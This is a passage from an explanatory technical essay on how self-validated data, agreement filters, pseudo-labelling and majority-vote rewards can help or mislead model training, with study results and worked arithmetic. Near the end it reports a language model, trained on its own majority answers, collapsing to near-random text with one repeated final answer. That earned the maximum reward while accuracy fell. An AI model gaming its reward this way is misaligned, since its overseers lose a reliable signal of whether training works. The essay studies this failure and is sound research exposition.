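Training penalises the model for any probability it gives to the wrong label. A model that gives a positive review a 98% chance of being positive still has a small penalty, and raising that chance to 99% reduces it. The easiest way to reduce the penalty across the whole dataset is to make all the weights larger. If a review has z = 2, the model gives it an 88% chance of being positive. Doubling the weights raises this to 98%, and doubling them again raises it to 99.97%.

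In ordinary data, mistakes and ambiguous examples limit this growth. If 30% of the people who write a particular line mean it negatively, a model that assigns 99% probability to the positive label will have a high loss on those cases. An agreement filter removes those cases, so they no longer limit the growth.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens without such a limit. Data are linearly separable if some straight boundary, or its equivalent in many dimensions, puts every example on the correct side. If h is a linear model, the data it accepts are separable by construction, because h's own boundary separates them. Soudry and colleagues prove that on separable data, with the standard training method and no penalty on large weights, the weights grow without end:

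w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t).

Here t is the number of training steps and ŵ gives the direction of the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from its nearest examples. The remainder ρ(t), which is unrelated to Howe's correlation, grows far more slowly, if at all. The model's confidence therefore approaches 100% for any example that isn't exactly on the final boundary.

The growth is slow, since log t only doubles between 1,000 training steps and a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) discusses the same result and describes how, late in training, the weights keep growing while the boundary turns slowly towards its final position.

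In the example with classes A and B, a logistic model trained on the accepted data would approach a boundary at 12, halfway between 8 and 16. It would put the small group in class B with increasing confidence. A model trained on all the data would approach a boundary at 14.5, halfway between 13 and 16, and its increasing confidence would be justified.

Neural networks can also become more confident in their mistakes without any agreement filter. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that, during ordinary training, a network's predictions on test examples became more confident whether they were right or wrong. After the 150th pass through the data, its average test loss began to rise, and misclassified examples accounted for all of the increase. The paper suggests that weight decay may help because it discourages large weights. Weight decay would also limit the growth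 of the weights in a logistic model trained on accepted data, but it wouldn't bring back the examples that could reveal which of the model's confident answers are wrong.

### When the filter removes bad labels

The filter also helps by removing most wrong labels if the model is accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the contributors' mistakes. For example, if a two-class model is right 90% of the time and 10% of the submitted labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors, the filter removes 90% of the wrong labels.

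| | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model correct | 81%, accepted | 9%, rejected |
| Model wrong | 9%, rejected | 1%, accepted |

With two classes, a wrong label and a wrong prediction always match, so the filter accepts the 1% of pairs where both are wrong. It accepts 82% of all pairs, which cuts the label error from 10% to 1/82, or 1.2%. It also rejects every correctly labeled pair that the model misclassifies. These pairs make up 9% of the data, the same share as the falsely labeled pairs it rejects.

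The benefit shrinks if the model is weaker or makes the same mistakes as people. If the model is right 70% of the time, 4.5% of the accepted labels are false, and if it guesses at random, the figure stays at 10%. If the model is right 90% of the time but half of the false labels fall on examples it gets wrong, 5.6% of the accepted labels are false, and if all of the false labels do, the filter removes nothing.

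Cleaner data do not necessarily lead to a better model. In the accepted data, 98.8% of the labels are true, yet a new model that fits them perfectly may be no better than h, which is right only 90% of the time. The false labels are all on inputs that h gets wrong, where correct labels would help most. Suppose the correct answer for some input is yes, h predicts no, and 100 people label the input with a 10% error rate. About 90 of them write yes, and the filter rejects those labels. It accepts the other ten or so, which say no, so every accepted label for that input is false.

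Without the filter, a counting model would receive 90 yes labels and 10 no labels for the same input and would soon learn the right answer. Unlike the filter's omissions, random errors like these tend to cancel out as data accumulate. The filter is therefore most useful when there are too few examples of each kind for that to happen, or when the learner memorises false labels.

Examples a model already classifies correctly can also make it harder to corrupt, as Harris suggested after the perceptron proved unstable on the fitness data. Suppose a counting model has 9 no and 1 yes on a question where no is correct. A vandal can reverse the answer with nine false submissions. After 100 more correct submissions, the vandal would need 109. The same 100 submissions would not protect a perceptron, because it doesn't update on examples it already classifies correctly.

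A nearest centroid model gains stability in a similar way because it stores a running average of each class. When a class already has n examples, a new one moves the average by 1/(n + 1) of its distance from that average. A mislabeled example at a distance of 10 moves the average by 0.91 if the class has ten examples, but by only 0.01 if it has 1,000.

Harris didn't test this explanation separately, but the arithmetic supports it. It also shows why honest corrections become less effective. In the "wicked" example, three positive reviews would have been enough to correct the seed model, but after the filter has accepted 30 negative ones, the correction would take 33.

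### Self-filtering in practice

Developers who train on internet data often want to filter it, because much of it is junk and nobody can check it by hand. Several methods use the model being trained to choose its own data, usually by selecting the examples with the lowest loss, meaning those the model fits best. The theory is that a network learns simple patterns before it memorises errors. Selecting by loss is a graded version of an agreement filter. Shen and Sanghavi (2019) alternated between filtering and retraining on small image datasets, with some success. According to a later study of self-filtering, they also showed that the approach recovers the truth in a family of simple models.

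In that later study, *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues (2026) tried it on a larger scale. They trained versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. CLIP turns an image and a caption into two lists of numbers and scores the pair by how similar the lists are. A high score suggests that the caption fits the image. A low score may mean that the caption is junk, or that the pair is correct but the model doesn't understand it yet. Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe distinguishing hard examples from noisy ones as a fundamental unsolved problem.

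Their method, Self-Filtering, takes a cautious approach to it:

1. Train the model for a while on all the data.
2. Score every pair with the current model and select the top 30%.
3. Add the selected pairs to the full dataset a second time, so that training draws on them twice as often.
4. Continue training on the new mixture, then score all the pairs again.

The selected pairs make up about 46% of the mixture, and every other pair still has a chance of appearing. A hard pair that isn't selected at first can therefore contribute to training and be selected later.

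The experiments used about 11.5 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Each model received the same amount of training, and Self-Filtering had eight rounds of selection. For comparison, the experiments also tested data selected with OpenAI's CLIP, a larger model trained on other data. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Training data | ImageNet | All 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0 | 19.0 |
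| Only the pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3 | 17.3 |
| All pairs plus those selected by OpenAI's CLIP | 9.8 | 19.6 |
| Self-Filtering | 9.6 | 19.2 |
| A new model trained on the final Self-Filtering mixture | 9.9 | 19.7 |

Training only on the selected pairs gave the worst results, even though a stronger model had selected them. Adding the selected pairs to the full dataset gave the best results, but the gains over the full dataset alone were small. On the 38-task average, the gains were within the variation between runs, which was about one point. The differences on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, are more convincing because scores there varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 between runs.

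A second experiment came closer to a pure agreement filter. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a model on all the data, used it to select the top 30% of pairs, trained a new model from scratch on only those, and repeated the process. The average score rose from 13.5 to 14.6, 15.4 and 15.6. Selecting data that a model already fits well can therefore help the next model, at least when training is short and the original data are noisy. But a single model trained on all the data for the same total amount of training scored 18.4.

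The length of training seems to matter a good deal. In another comparison, training only on the pairs selected by OpenAI's CLIP gave the best results early on, but training on the mixture gave better results later. A new model can learn the basics faster from clean, easy examples. Once it has learned them, it needs examples that the filter would have left out.

Nicolicioiu and colleagues warn that their approach tends to select samples that confirm what the model already understands, and they expect the mixture to reduce this problem but not eliminate it. Filtering with an older model also makes the data out of date. OpenAI's CLIP has trouble with images related to Covid-19 and the game Wordle, both of which appeared after its training. A dataset of only the pairs CLIP scores highly would probably contain few good examples of either, so a new model trained on it would have little chance to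 learn about them.

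## What happens when the model supplies the labels as well?

When the model labels the data itself, its mistakes go into the training set as labels, whereas they are mostly missing when people label the data and submit only what the model gets right. Self-training, in which a model repeatedly predicts labels and retrains on them, has still produced some very good image classifiers. Whether it improves a model or reinforces its errors depends largely on how accurate the model is at the start and which predictions pass the confidence threshold.

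### The loss and the threshold

Suppose the film program has learned from 100 labelled reviews and now labels another 10,000 itself. For each unlabelled review u, the more probable label becomes the pseudo-label ỹ, and its probability is the model's confidence, c. A threshold τ decides whether the pseudo-label counts:

m = 1 if c ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The program then trains on both sets of reviews, with the loss

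L = average of −log p(y | x) + λ × average of m × (−log p(ỹ | u)).

The first average covers the labelled reviews, the second covers all the unlabelled ones, and λ sets how much the second counts. Each −log term is a penalty that shrinks as the model gives the label a higher probability. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this form to describe a family of methods in *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*. One of the best known, FixMatch (2020), sets τ at 0.95.

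Suppose the program gives the line about the power cut a 96% chance of being positive. The pseudo-label is then "positive", so the penalty is 0.04 and training raises that estimate towards 100%. If a person had labelled the line negative, the penalty would be 3.2, about 80 times as large, and training would push the program towards the right answer.

A model that trains on its own pseudo-labels for unaltered images learns little except to be more confident. FixMatch makes pseudo-labels more useful by altering the images, as Wang, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Self-Tuning for Data-Efficient Deep Learning*. The model predicts a label for a slightly altered image, then trains to give the same label to a heavily altered version. Because it may get the heavily altered version wrong, it can learn something even from an image it already classifies correctly.

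*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) traces the basic method to a 1965 paper by Scudder. Yarowsky used it with a fixed confidence threshold in 1995, and Lee applied it to deep neural networks in 2013, taking the network's most probable class as the pseudo-label. *MTSSL* (2026) describes the threshold as still the main defence against wrong pseudo-labels.

### Confirmation bias

The standard account of what goes wrong is *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019), which defines confirmation bias as overfitting to incorrect pseudo-labels that the network predicted. The network becomes more confident in its errors, which then tend to be harder to correct.

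They demonstrated this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They gave the network the true labels of only 500 or 4,000 images, and it predicted the rest, updating these pseudo-labels after every pass through the data. They set no confidence threshold, so the network trained on every prediction. The pseudo-labels were "soft", meaning they recorded a probability for each class instead of a single class.

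The network trained on pseudo-labels and 500 true labels was wrong on 52.4% of the validation images, while a network trained on 500 true labels alone was wrong on 43.6% of the test images. The comparison is loose because the second network also benefited from extra image alterations, but it suggests that the pseudo-labels may have hurt accuracy more than they helped. As training went on, the network trained on pseudo-labels also assigned much higher confidence to its wrong predictions.

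Arazo and colleagues tried two main remedies. The first, mixup, trains the network on blends of two examples, p and q:

x = δx_p + (1 − δ)x_q
y = δy_p + (1 − δ)y_q.

If δ is 0.7, a cat picture and a dog picture become one image with one label, both 70% cat. Training on such labels discourages the network from giving any class a probability near 100%, so a wrong pseudo-label does less damage.

The second remedy is to guarantee a minimum number of true labels in each batch, the group of images the network processes before each update. If there are 500 labelled images in total, a batch of 100 would normally contain only about one, and the pseudo-labels would dominate the loss. Arazo and colleagues raised the number to 16 by repeating the labelled images more often.

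| Training method | Error with 500 true labels | Error with 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

The remedies matter most when true labels are scarce. Repeating those labels more often does not always help, though. With 64 true labels per batch, the error for 500 labels rose to 19.4%. The results also depended on the network. A different design had an error of 29.5% with the same two remedies and needed additional ones to reach 10.9%.

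How long a model trains on its pseudo-labels before replacing them also matters. *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested this on speech recordings, which the model had to label for emotion and stressed words. With 50 passes through the data between rounds of labelling, its accuracy on emotions fell well below that of the seed model. On stressed words, with 1% of the data labelled at the start, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. Ten passes gave the most reliable results. A model that trains for longer has more time to fit the errors in its current labels, and those errors then affect the next set of labels it produces.

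Repeated self-training can make a model worse even without a collapse. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* analyses linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features, in cases with more weights than the data can determine. Each new model is an imperfect copy of the last, losing some of the random noise in the original labels but also some of the real pattern. Error therefore falls at first and later rises, which is a reason to stop after a few rounds.

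### The threshold dilemma

A confidence threshold keeps out many wrong labels, but it also makes the data less varied. In the earlier example, the program accepted 700 of 1,000 film reviews and mislabelled 50 of them. At a stricter threshold it might accept 400 and mislabel only five, but the 400 would include hardly any sarcastic reviews.

Jin, Che and Chen (2024) measured both sides of this trade-off in *Rethinking Self-training for Semi-supervised Landmark Detection*. They trained a landmark detector, which marks points on an image such as the corners of the eyes, on 1.6% of a face dataset and had it label the rest. They then compared the distribution of landmark positions in each set of labels with the distribution in the true labels of the remaining images. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ.

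| Set of labels | KL divergence from the true labels |
|---|---|
| The small labelled set | 2.70 |
| Confident pseudo-labels | 1.69 |
| All pseudo-labels | 0.45 |

By this measure, selecting the confident predictions made the data much less representative. But the measure compares whole distributions, so it can miss individual errors that cancel out. In a test with 5% of the images labelled, Jin and colleagues trained a detector on all the pseudo-labels. It soon stopped improving, and its labels got worse after two rounds. A method that started with the most confident labels and gradually added others kept improving.

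Their own solution keeps every pseudo-label but at first requires the detector to match only its rough position. The required precision increases from round to round. The detector uses the pseudo-labels to get a better starting point, then trains on them together with the true labels. On one face dataset, this beat the best earlier methods by 5.7%.

A confidence threshold can also produce accurate labels that are almost useless. Bou Dagher, Bu-Dager and Zegarlinski (2026), in *Label-Efficient Learning for Ground-Based Sky-Image Classification*, trained a classifier to sort photographs of the sky into seven types. They gave it between 100 and 4,000 of the 10,000 true labels and accepted its other predictions when its confidence was at least 95%. With 100 true labels, 34.5% of the unlabelled images passed the threshold, and 94.6% of those were labelled correctly. With 4,000, 66.6% passed, and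 97.7% of those were correct.

Bou Dagher and colleagues then compared the retrained model with a control given the same amount of extra training with only the true labels. The pseudo-labels changed accuracy by between −0.65 and +0.12 percentage points on average, depending on the number of true labels. Clear skies were over-represented among the accepted images, and the "Mixed" type was under-represented. Nearly all the pseudo-labels were true, but few were for images the model tends to get wrong, as happens when contributors submit only what a model gets right.

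This experiment's design probably limited how much pseudo-labels could help. Bou Dagher and colleagues kept most of the network fixed and didn't alter the images, so the model couldn't learn from harder versions of pictures it had already labelled correctly.

To see which images a threshold discards, Jiang and colleagues stopped FixMatch halfway through training on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. They divided each image's distance from the centre of its true class by its distance from the nearest other class. A ratio near 1 means that the image lies close to the boundary between two classes. The median ratio was 0.43 for accepted images and 0.99 for rejected ones, so the threshold tended to remove the examples that show where one class ends and the next begins.

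Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. When Jiang and colleagues reduced it from 0.95 to 0.90 in FlexMatch, a related method, accuracy on images near a boundary rose only from 33.3% to 34.2%, and overall accuracy fell slightly. In all three methods they tested, reusing rejected images with their original pseudo-labels was worse than discarding the images, because many of those labels were wrong.

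Correcting the labels first did help. Jiang and colleagues added a small second network that proposes new labels for the rejected images. They train it by making a trial update to the main model with the proposed labels and checking whether the model would do better on the true labels and the most confident pseudo-labels. This raised accuracy near the boundaries to 46.1%. It also lowered the overall error in all 30 combinations of method and dataset they tried, by an average of 1.5 points. Many of the individual gains were smaller than the variation between runs, but improvement in all 30 combinations is hard to attribute to chance.

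Confidence is also a crude measure of reliability. A confidence threshold treats a prediction of 60%, 39% and 1% across three classes the same as one of 60%, 20% and 20%, even though the first has one serious alternative and the second has two weak ones. *CoVar* (2026) therefore also accounts for how the remaining probability is spread.

The confidence threshold is popular but has little theory behind it. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026) calls its justification heuristic and derives the bias that a threshold creates when researchers later use the pseudo-labels in a regression. For example, a sociologist who lets a model classify survey answers and keeps only the confident classifications could get a biased estimate.

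### Rare classes

A threshold that looks accurate overall can do badly on a rare class. Suppose 900 of 1,000 unlabelled examples belong to a common class and 100 to a rare one. The model accepts 720 of the common examples, all with the right label. It accepts only 20 of the rare ones and assigns half of those to the common class. The pseudo-labels are then 98.6% correct, but the rare class has shrunk from 10% of the data to 1.4% of the labels, which makes the next model even less likely to predict it.

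Rare classes start at a disadvantage because they have fewer true labels. When Bou Dagher and colleagues labelled 1% of their images, they had about 22 clear skies but only three Mixed ones. Similarity between classes matters too. The classifier did worse on "Stratocumulus" than on "Cumulus", despite having more than twice as many images of it, because Stratocumulus looks so much like another type. Mixed skies are both rare and hard to recognise, so we can't separate the two effects in this study.

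One response is to set a different threshold for each class. The model might need 95% confidence to label a sky as clear but only 70% to label it as Mixed. This admits more examples of the difficult class, along with more mistakes. FlexMatch uses thresholds that vary by class, and FreeMatch adjusts its thresholds automatically as training proceeds. Jiang and colleagues ran both against FixMatch, which uses one fixed threshold, and found the following error rates, averaged over three runs:

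| Dataset and number of true labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch | FreeMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 100 labels | 53.2% | 42.7% | 38.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 200 labels | 31.6% | 27.1% | 21.4% |
| STL-10 (photographs), 40 labels | 18.8% | 14.1% | 12.8% |
| STL-10, 100 labels | 6.0% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
| TissueMNIST (tissue images), 100 labels | 55.1% | 57.8% | 57.4% |
| TissueMNIST, 200 labels | 53.2% | 54.5% | 53.8% |

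Adaptive thresholds helped a lot on photographs when there were very few true labels, but not on the tissue images, where all three methods were wrong more than half the time. The classes in CIFAR-100 are equally common, so the gains there must come from adjusting for how difficult each class is, not how rare.

These thresholds are hard to set well because a model's confidence differs between labelled and unlabelled data. *ThreshGuide* (2026) trained a model to outline organs in abdominal scans and found that its confidence rose faster on the labelled scans it trained on than on other scans. The gap varied considerably by organ, so a threshold chosen from the training scans could be too strict for some organs in new scans.

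Class thresholds also can't protect a group that is only a small part of a class, such as sarcastic reviews within the film program's negative class. If the program gives a sarcastic review a 99% chance of being positive, lowering the threshold for negative reviews won't change that label.

### When the true labels are a biased sample

In experiments, self-training usually starts from a random sample of labelled examples. Odonnat, Feofanov and Redko (2024), in *Leveraging Ensemble Diversity for Robust Self-Training*, tested it with biased samples. Within each class, they favoured examples that were extreme along the direction of greatest variation. They used 13 datasets and repeated each test nine times.

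Self-training failed most clearly on a mushroom dataset in which 80 of the 6,093 examples were labelled. A model trained on only those 80 was right 69.5% of the time. After self-training with a threshold of 0.8, accuracy fell to 59.5%. A method that added pseudo-labels in stages, starting with the most confident, reached 63.0%. But a third method, which chose its threshold by weighing the estimated error against the number of labels accepted, reached 72.2%.

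With the fixed threshold, self-training finished below the original model on four of the 13 datasets, and only the loss on mushrooms was large. On a dataset of handwritten digits, it gained almost five points despite the biased sample. Biased labels therefore make self-training riskier but not always harmful.

Biased samples can reverse the usual advice to set a high confidence threshold. Odonnat and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.7 to 0.95 on three datasets. The choice made little difference with random samples, but a lower threshold was usually better with biased ones. This is probably because the model is most confident about examples that resemble the biased sample, so a strict threshold mostly adds examples similar to those already in it.

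Their remedy replaces the model's confidence with agreement among several classifiers. Five simple classifiers learn to fit the true labels while disagreeing with each other as much as possible on the unlabelled examples. If h_m(x) is the list of probabilities that classifier m gives for x, the agreement score is

s(x) = average of h_m(x) · h_k(x) over all pairs of classifiers.

The dot means multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities for each class and adding the results. Two classifiers that both give probabilities of 90% and 10% score 0.82. If one of them gives 10% and 90% instead, they score 0.18. If five classifiers fit the same labels but can still disagree about an example, the labels don't determine its answer, so the example is left out.

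With this score, accuracy on the mushroom dataset rose from 59.5% to 71.4% for the fixed threshold and from 63.0% to 77.6% for the staged method. The score improved results on most of the other datasets but lowered the fixed-threshold result by four points on one. The classifiers all learn from the same biased labels, so they can still agree on a wrong answer.

The experiment differs from a self-validated dataset in that Odonnat and colleagues chose unusual examples, whereas an agreement filter would favour examples that are easy for the seed model. Their results show that self-training can amplify bias in the starting data, but they don't show how much damage an agreement filter's bias would do.

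### When self-training works

Under good conditions, self-training can come close to the results of full human labelling. In *Meta Pseudo Labels*, Pham, Dai and colleagues (2020) used two networks, a teacher that writes pseudo-labels and a student that learns from them. Each round has two steps:

1. The teacher labels a batch of unlabelled images, and the student makes one update based on those labels.
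2. The student takes a test on images with true labels, and the teacher changes so that its future pseudo-labels will improve the student's score.

With true labels for 10% of ImageNet, this method classified 73.9% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.9% for a network of the same design trained on all the labels. A larger version, trained with all of ImageNet's labels and 300 million unlabelled images, reached 90.2%, which was 1.6 points above the previous record.

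Here the true labels start the process and then keep correcting the teacher. Pham and colleagues compared this method with ordinary pseudo-labelling on a toy problem with 2,000 points in two crescent shapes, only six of them labelled. Ordinary pseudo-labelling started from a poor classifier and ended up misclassifying half the points, including some of the labelled ones. With feedback from the six true labels, the teacher usually found the right boundary.

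The most useful theory of when self-training works comes from Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They consider a new model that fits the pseudo-labels while also giving the same answer to slightly altered versions of an example. Two examples are neighbours if small alterations can make them coincide. Wei and colleagues prove that the new model improves on the pseudo-labels under three main conditions:

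- **A good enough start.** In every class, fewer than a third of the pseudo-labels are wrong.
- **Expansion.** Any group of examples within a class, up to the size of the largest share of errors, has a neighbourhood in that class more than three times as large as the group itself.
- **Separation.** Small alterations almost never change an example's true class.

Let c be the expansion factor or 1 divided by the largest share of errors in any class, whichever is smaller, and let μ be the share of examples that violate separation. Then

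new error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

If c is 6, the pseudo-labels are wrong 10% of the time and μ is 0.1%, the new error is at most 4.2%. If c is only 3, the first term of the bound equals the original error, so the bound no longer guarantees an improvement.

The proof relies on correctly labelled neighbours outnumbering wrongly labelled ones. Suppose some dog photographs have the pseudo-label "cat", but most photographs similar to them have the label "dog". A model that gives similar photographs the same answer can't fit both sets of labels. It does better overall by fitting the larger set, so it labels the other photographs "dog" too.

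*Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (2021) proves a similar result for linear classifiers when the class centres are far enough apart. As Amini and colleagues summarise it, a model with d input variables can get within ε of the lowest possible error rate using a number of unlabelled examples proportional to d/ε². Again, the initial error must be below a fixed limit.

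Experiments also support the need for a good start. Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022), in *Training from a Better Start Point*, ran FlexMatch on another two-crescent problem. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class, but much less accurate with two. Briefly adding better labels from another method helped most at the very start of training. Wang, Gao and colleagues found that FixMatch's accuracy dropped quickly as they increased the number of bird species from 10 to 200, even with 15% of the images labelled throughout. They recommend starting from a network already trained on a large collection of other images.

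The film program can meet the first of Wei and colleagues' conditions and still fail the others. Suppose the data contain 450 plain negative reviews and 100 sarcastic negative ones. If the program mislabels 5% of the plain reviews and 80% of the sarcastic ones, about 19% of the negative class has the wrong pseudo-label, well below a third. But the sarcastic reviews may mainly resemble each other. They would then have few correctly labelled neighbours in their own class, and expansion would fail.

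Separation is also doubtful. If an alteration removes the last four words from the sarcastic comment "Two hours I will treasure forever, especially the power cut", only praise remains. A training method that requires the same answer for both versions would then teach the model to label sarcasm and praise alike.

The theorem can still hold when the set of true labels is biased. Wei and colleagues allow the labelled data to come from a different source, provided that the pseudo-labels are accurate enough on the unlabelled data. A biased sample makes that accuracy less likely. If the sample contains no sarcasm, the seed model may get nearly all sarcastic reviews wrong, and nothing in the labelled data would reveal it. The model's confidence also becomes a less reliable guide to whether its labels are right. *C-Score* (2026) notes that pseudo-labelling works when the labelled and unlabelled data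 come from the same distribution, and that it relies on confident predictions being right.

A confidence threshold can also weaken expansion. Wei and colleagues assume that the new model learns from all the pseudo-labels, not just the confident ones. A threshold may discard examples that connect an unusual group to the rest of its class, such as mildly ironic reviews that resemble both sarcastic reviews and plain complaints. Without them, the correct labels on plain complaints can't spread to the sarcastic reviews.

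## When can a language model learn from its own majority answers?

A language model can learn from its own majority answers as long as its mistakes on different problems have little in common. If training continues too long, the model may become more consistent without becoming more accurate, and in the worst case it gives every problem the same answer.

Learning from majority answers relies on a language model choosing its words partly at random, so it can solve the same problem many times and reach different answers. The most frequent answer is usually more accurate than one from a single attempt.

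### The majority-vote reward

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The rewards for maths problems normally come from an answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, replaced the key with a vote. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model on the same questions it will be tested on, without the answers:

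1. The model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most frequent one as the label.
3. Each solution earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. The model trains on 32 of the solutions, which makes the rewarded ones more likely and the others less likely.
5. The updated model starts again with new solutions and a new vote.

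Step 3 is the majority-vote reward. Each reward is measured relative to the group's average, as in the group-based training described earlier. If 24 of the 32 solutions match the label, the average reward is 0.75, so a matching solution scores 0.25 above average and any other solution scores 0.75 below.

The resulting dataset is self-validated because each label is the model's own most common answer. The model can still learn from it as long as some of the model's solutions reach a different answer from the label.

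Training a model on its own majority answers looks circular. If 40% of the model's solutions to a problem end in 12 and 30% end in 15, training on that problem favours 12, whichever answer is correct. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified model trained on one problem. Unless something pushes the model to keep exploring, it almost always settles on the answer that was most common at the start.

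A larger vote doesn't solve this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of wrong labels. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or that answer happens to lose the vote. For a problem with two possible answers, the chance that the most likely answer loses is at most

exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²),

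where m is the number of solutions and ρ is the chance that any one of them is correct. With 65 solutions and ρ = 0.7, the vote is wrong at most 0.6% of the time. With ρ = 0.3, it is wrong at least 99.4% of the time, and more solutions only make the error more certain. Such a vote can look just as decisive as a correct one, so in general these errors can't be identified without outside supervision.

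### Why it works anyway

Zuo and colleagues nevertheless found large gains. They tested their method on competition problems (AIME 2024 and AMC), a broader set of maths problems (MATH-500) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). The table shows the average accuracy of single answers before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
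| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers, each taken from 64 solutions, also rose from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500 (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*). If the model had only learned to repeat its original majority answers, its accuracy could not have exceeded 66.4%.

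Some of the gain may have little to do with mathematics. Before training, a smaller Qwen model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, probably because it often failed to finish or to state a clear answer. Training raised its score on the easiest problems to 71.2% and shortened its solutions to them from about 2,340 tokens (words or parts of words) to 620. Qwen models can also improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, as Wilson and colleagues point out, so the Llama results are important evidence that the method works beyond Qwen.

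Zuo and colleagues attribute part of the success to what they call a "lucky hit", in which a wrong label can still lead to the right reward. Suppose that, out of 100 solutions, 17 give the wrong answer 12, three give the correct answer 15, and the other 80 give various other wrong answers. As the most common answer, 12 becomes the label. The 80 other wrong answers earn nothing, just as they would with an answer key, so 80% of the rewards are right even though the label is wrong.

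At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers were correct only 37% of the time, but 92% of the rewards were right. The 92% figure makes the labels look better than they are. In the example, the majority answer is wrong, so every rewarded solution is wrong and all three correct ones go unrewarded.

### The consensus trap

Lucky hits, in which a wrong answer is correctly denied a reward because it differs from a wrong label, become rarer as training makes the model more consistent. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the result the consensus trap in *CoVerRL*. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward, the share of correct rewards fell from about 95% to 80%, while the share of correct labels stayed near 70%. The two shares would be equal if every solution matched its label, so the rewards had lost more than half of their accuracy advantage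 over the labels.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer earns rewards and so gains votes in each round. It proposes using external tools to check the answers. Pan and colleagues instead train the model to check itself:

1. The model writes 32 solutions, and the most frequent answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The same model reads up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer and judges whether each is correct. The problem stays in the training data only if most of the judgements are favourable.
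3. The model also judges a solution with the least common answer, as many times as it judged the majority's solutions. Training rewards it for accepting the majority's solutions and rejecting this one.
4. Where the model finds an error, it tries to correct the solution, and it trains on those attempts too.

With this method, more than 90% of the rewards remained correct, and label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Across three models and four sets of questions, first answers were 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate on average than with plain majority voting. After the models checked and revised their answers, the advantage was 4.7 to 5.9 points.

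A checker trained on majority answers can find errors in them. Pan and colleagues think this is because it examines the reasoning as well as the answer. When they removed the written reasoning from its checks, it soon produced little more than "The answer is correct" or "The answer is wrong", and became less accurate.

By the end, the checker still missed more than half of the incorrect solutions, although the share it rejected had risen from 22% to nearly half. It also rejected about 5% of the correct ones. Some of the rise in label accuracy therefore comes from dropping problems, which may reduce coverage. A simpler filter dropped problems where the top answer had a low share of the votes. It helped only at first, because training soon made the model agree with itself on wrong answers too.

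Training on majority answers can also fail completely. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority-vote reward to train on three collections of maths problems. Accuracy on other problems at first rose about as fast as with true labels, and it peaked at roughly double the original model's. But with training on DAPO, a difficult collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training with true labels continued to improve the model.

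After the collapse, the model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This earned the highest possible reward because identical answers always match the majority. The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **Stopping early.** True labels for 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, were enough to show when accuracy had peaked.
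- **Fixing the labels.** They took the majority answers from the original model and never updated them. Training was more stable and accuracy was about as good.
- **Using easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the original model agreed with itself most. This delayed the collapse considerably, and accuracy reached about the level of training on all of DAPO with true labels.

The last remedy resembles a mild agreement filter, and it is good evidence that favouring agreement can help. It helps by leaving out the harder problems, where majority answers are presumably less reliable.

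*Co-rewarding* (2025) traces the collapse to a reward that the model produces from a single view of the data. It recommends adding another view and making the reward less dependent on the current model.

### Error coherence

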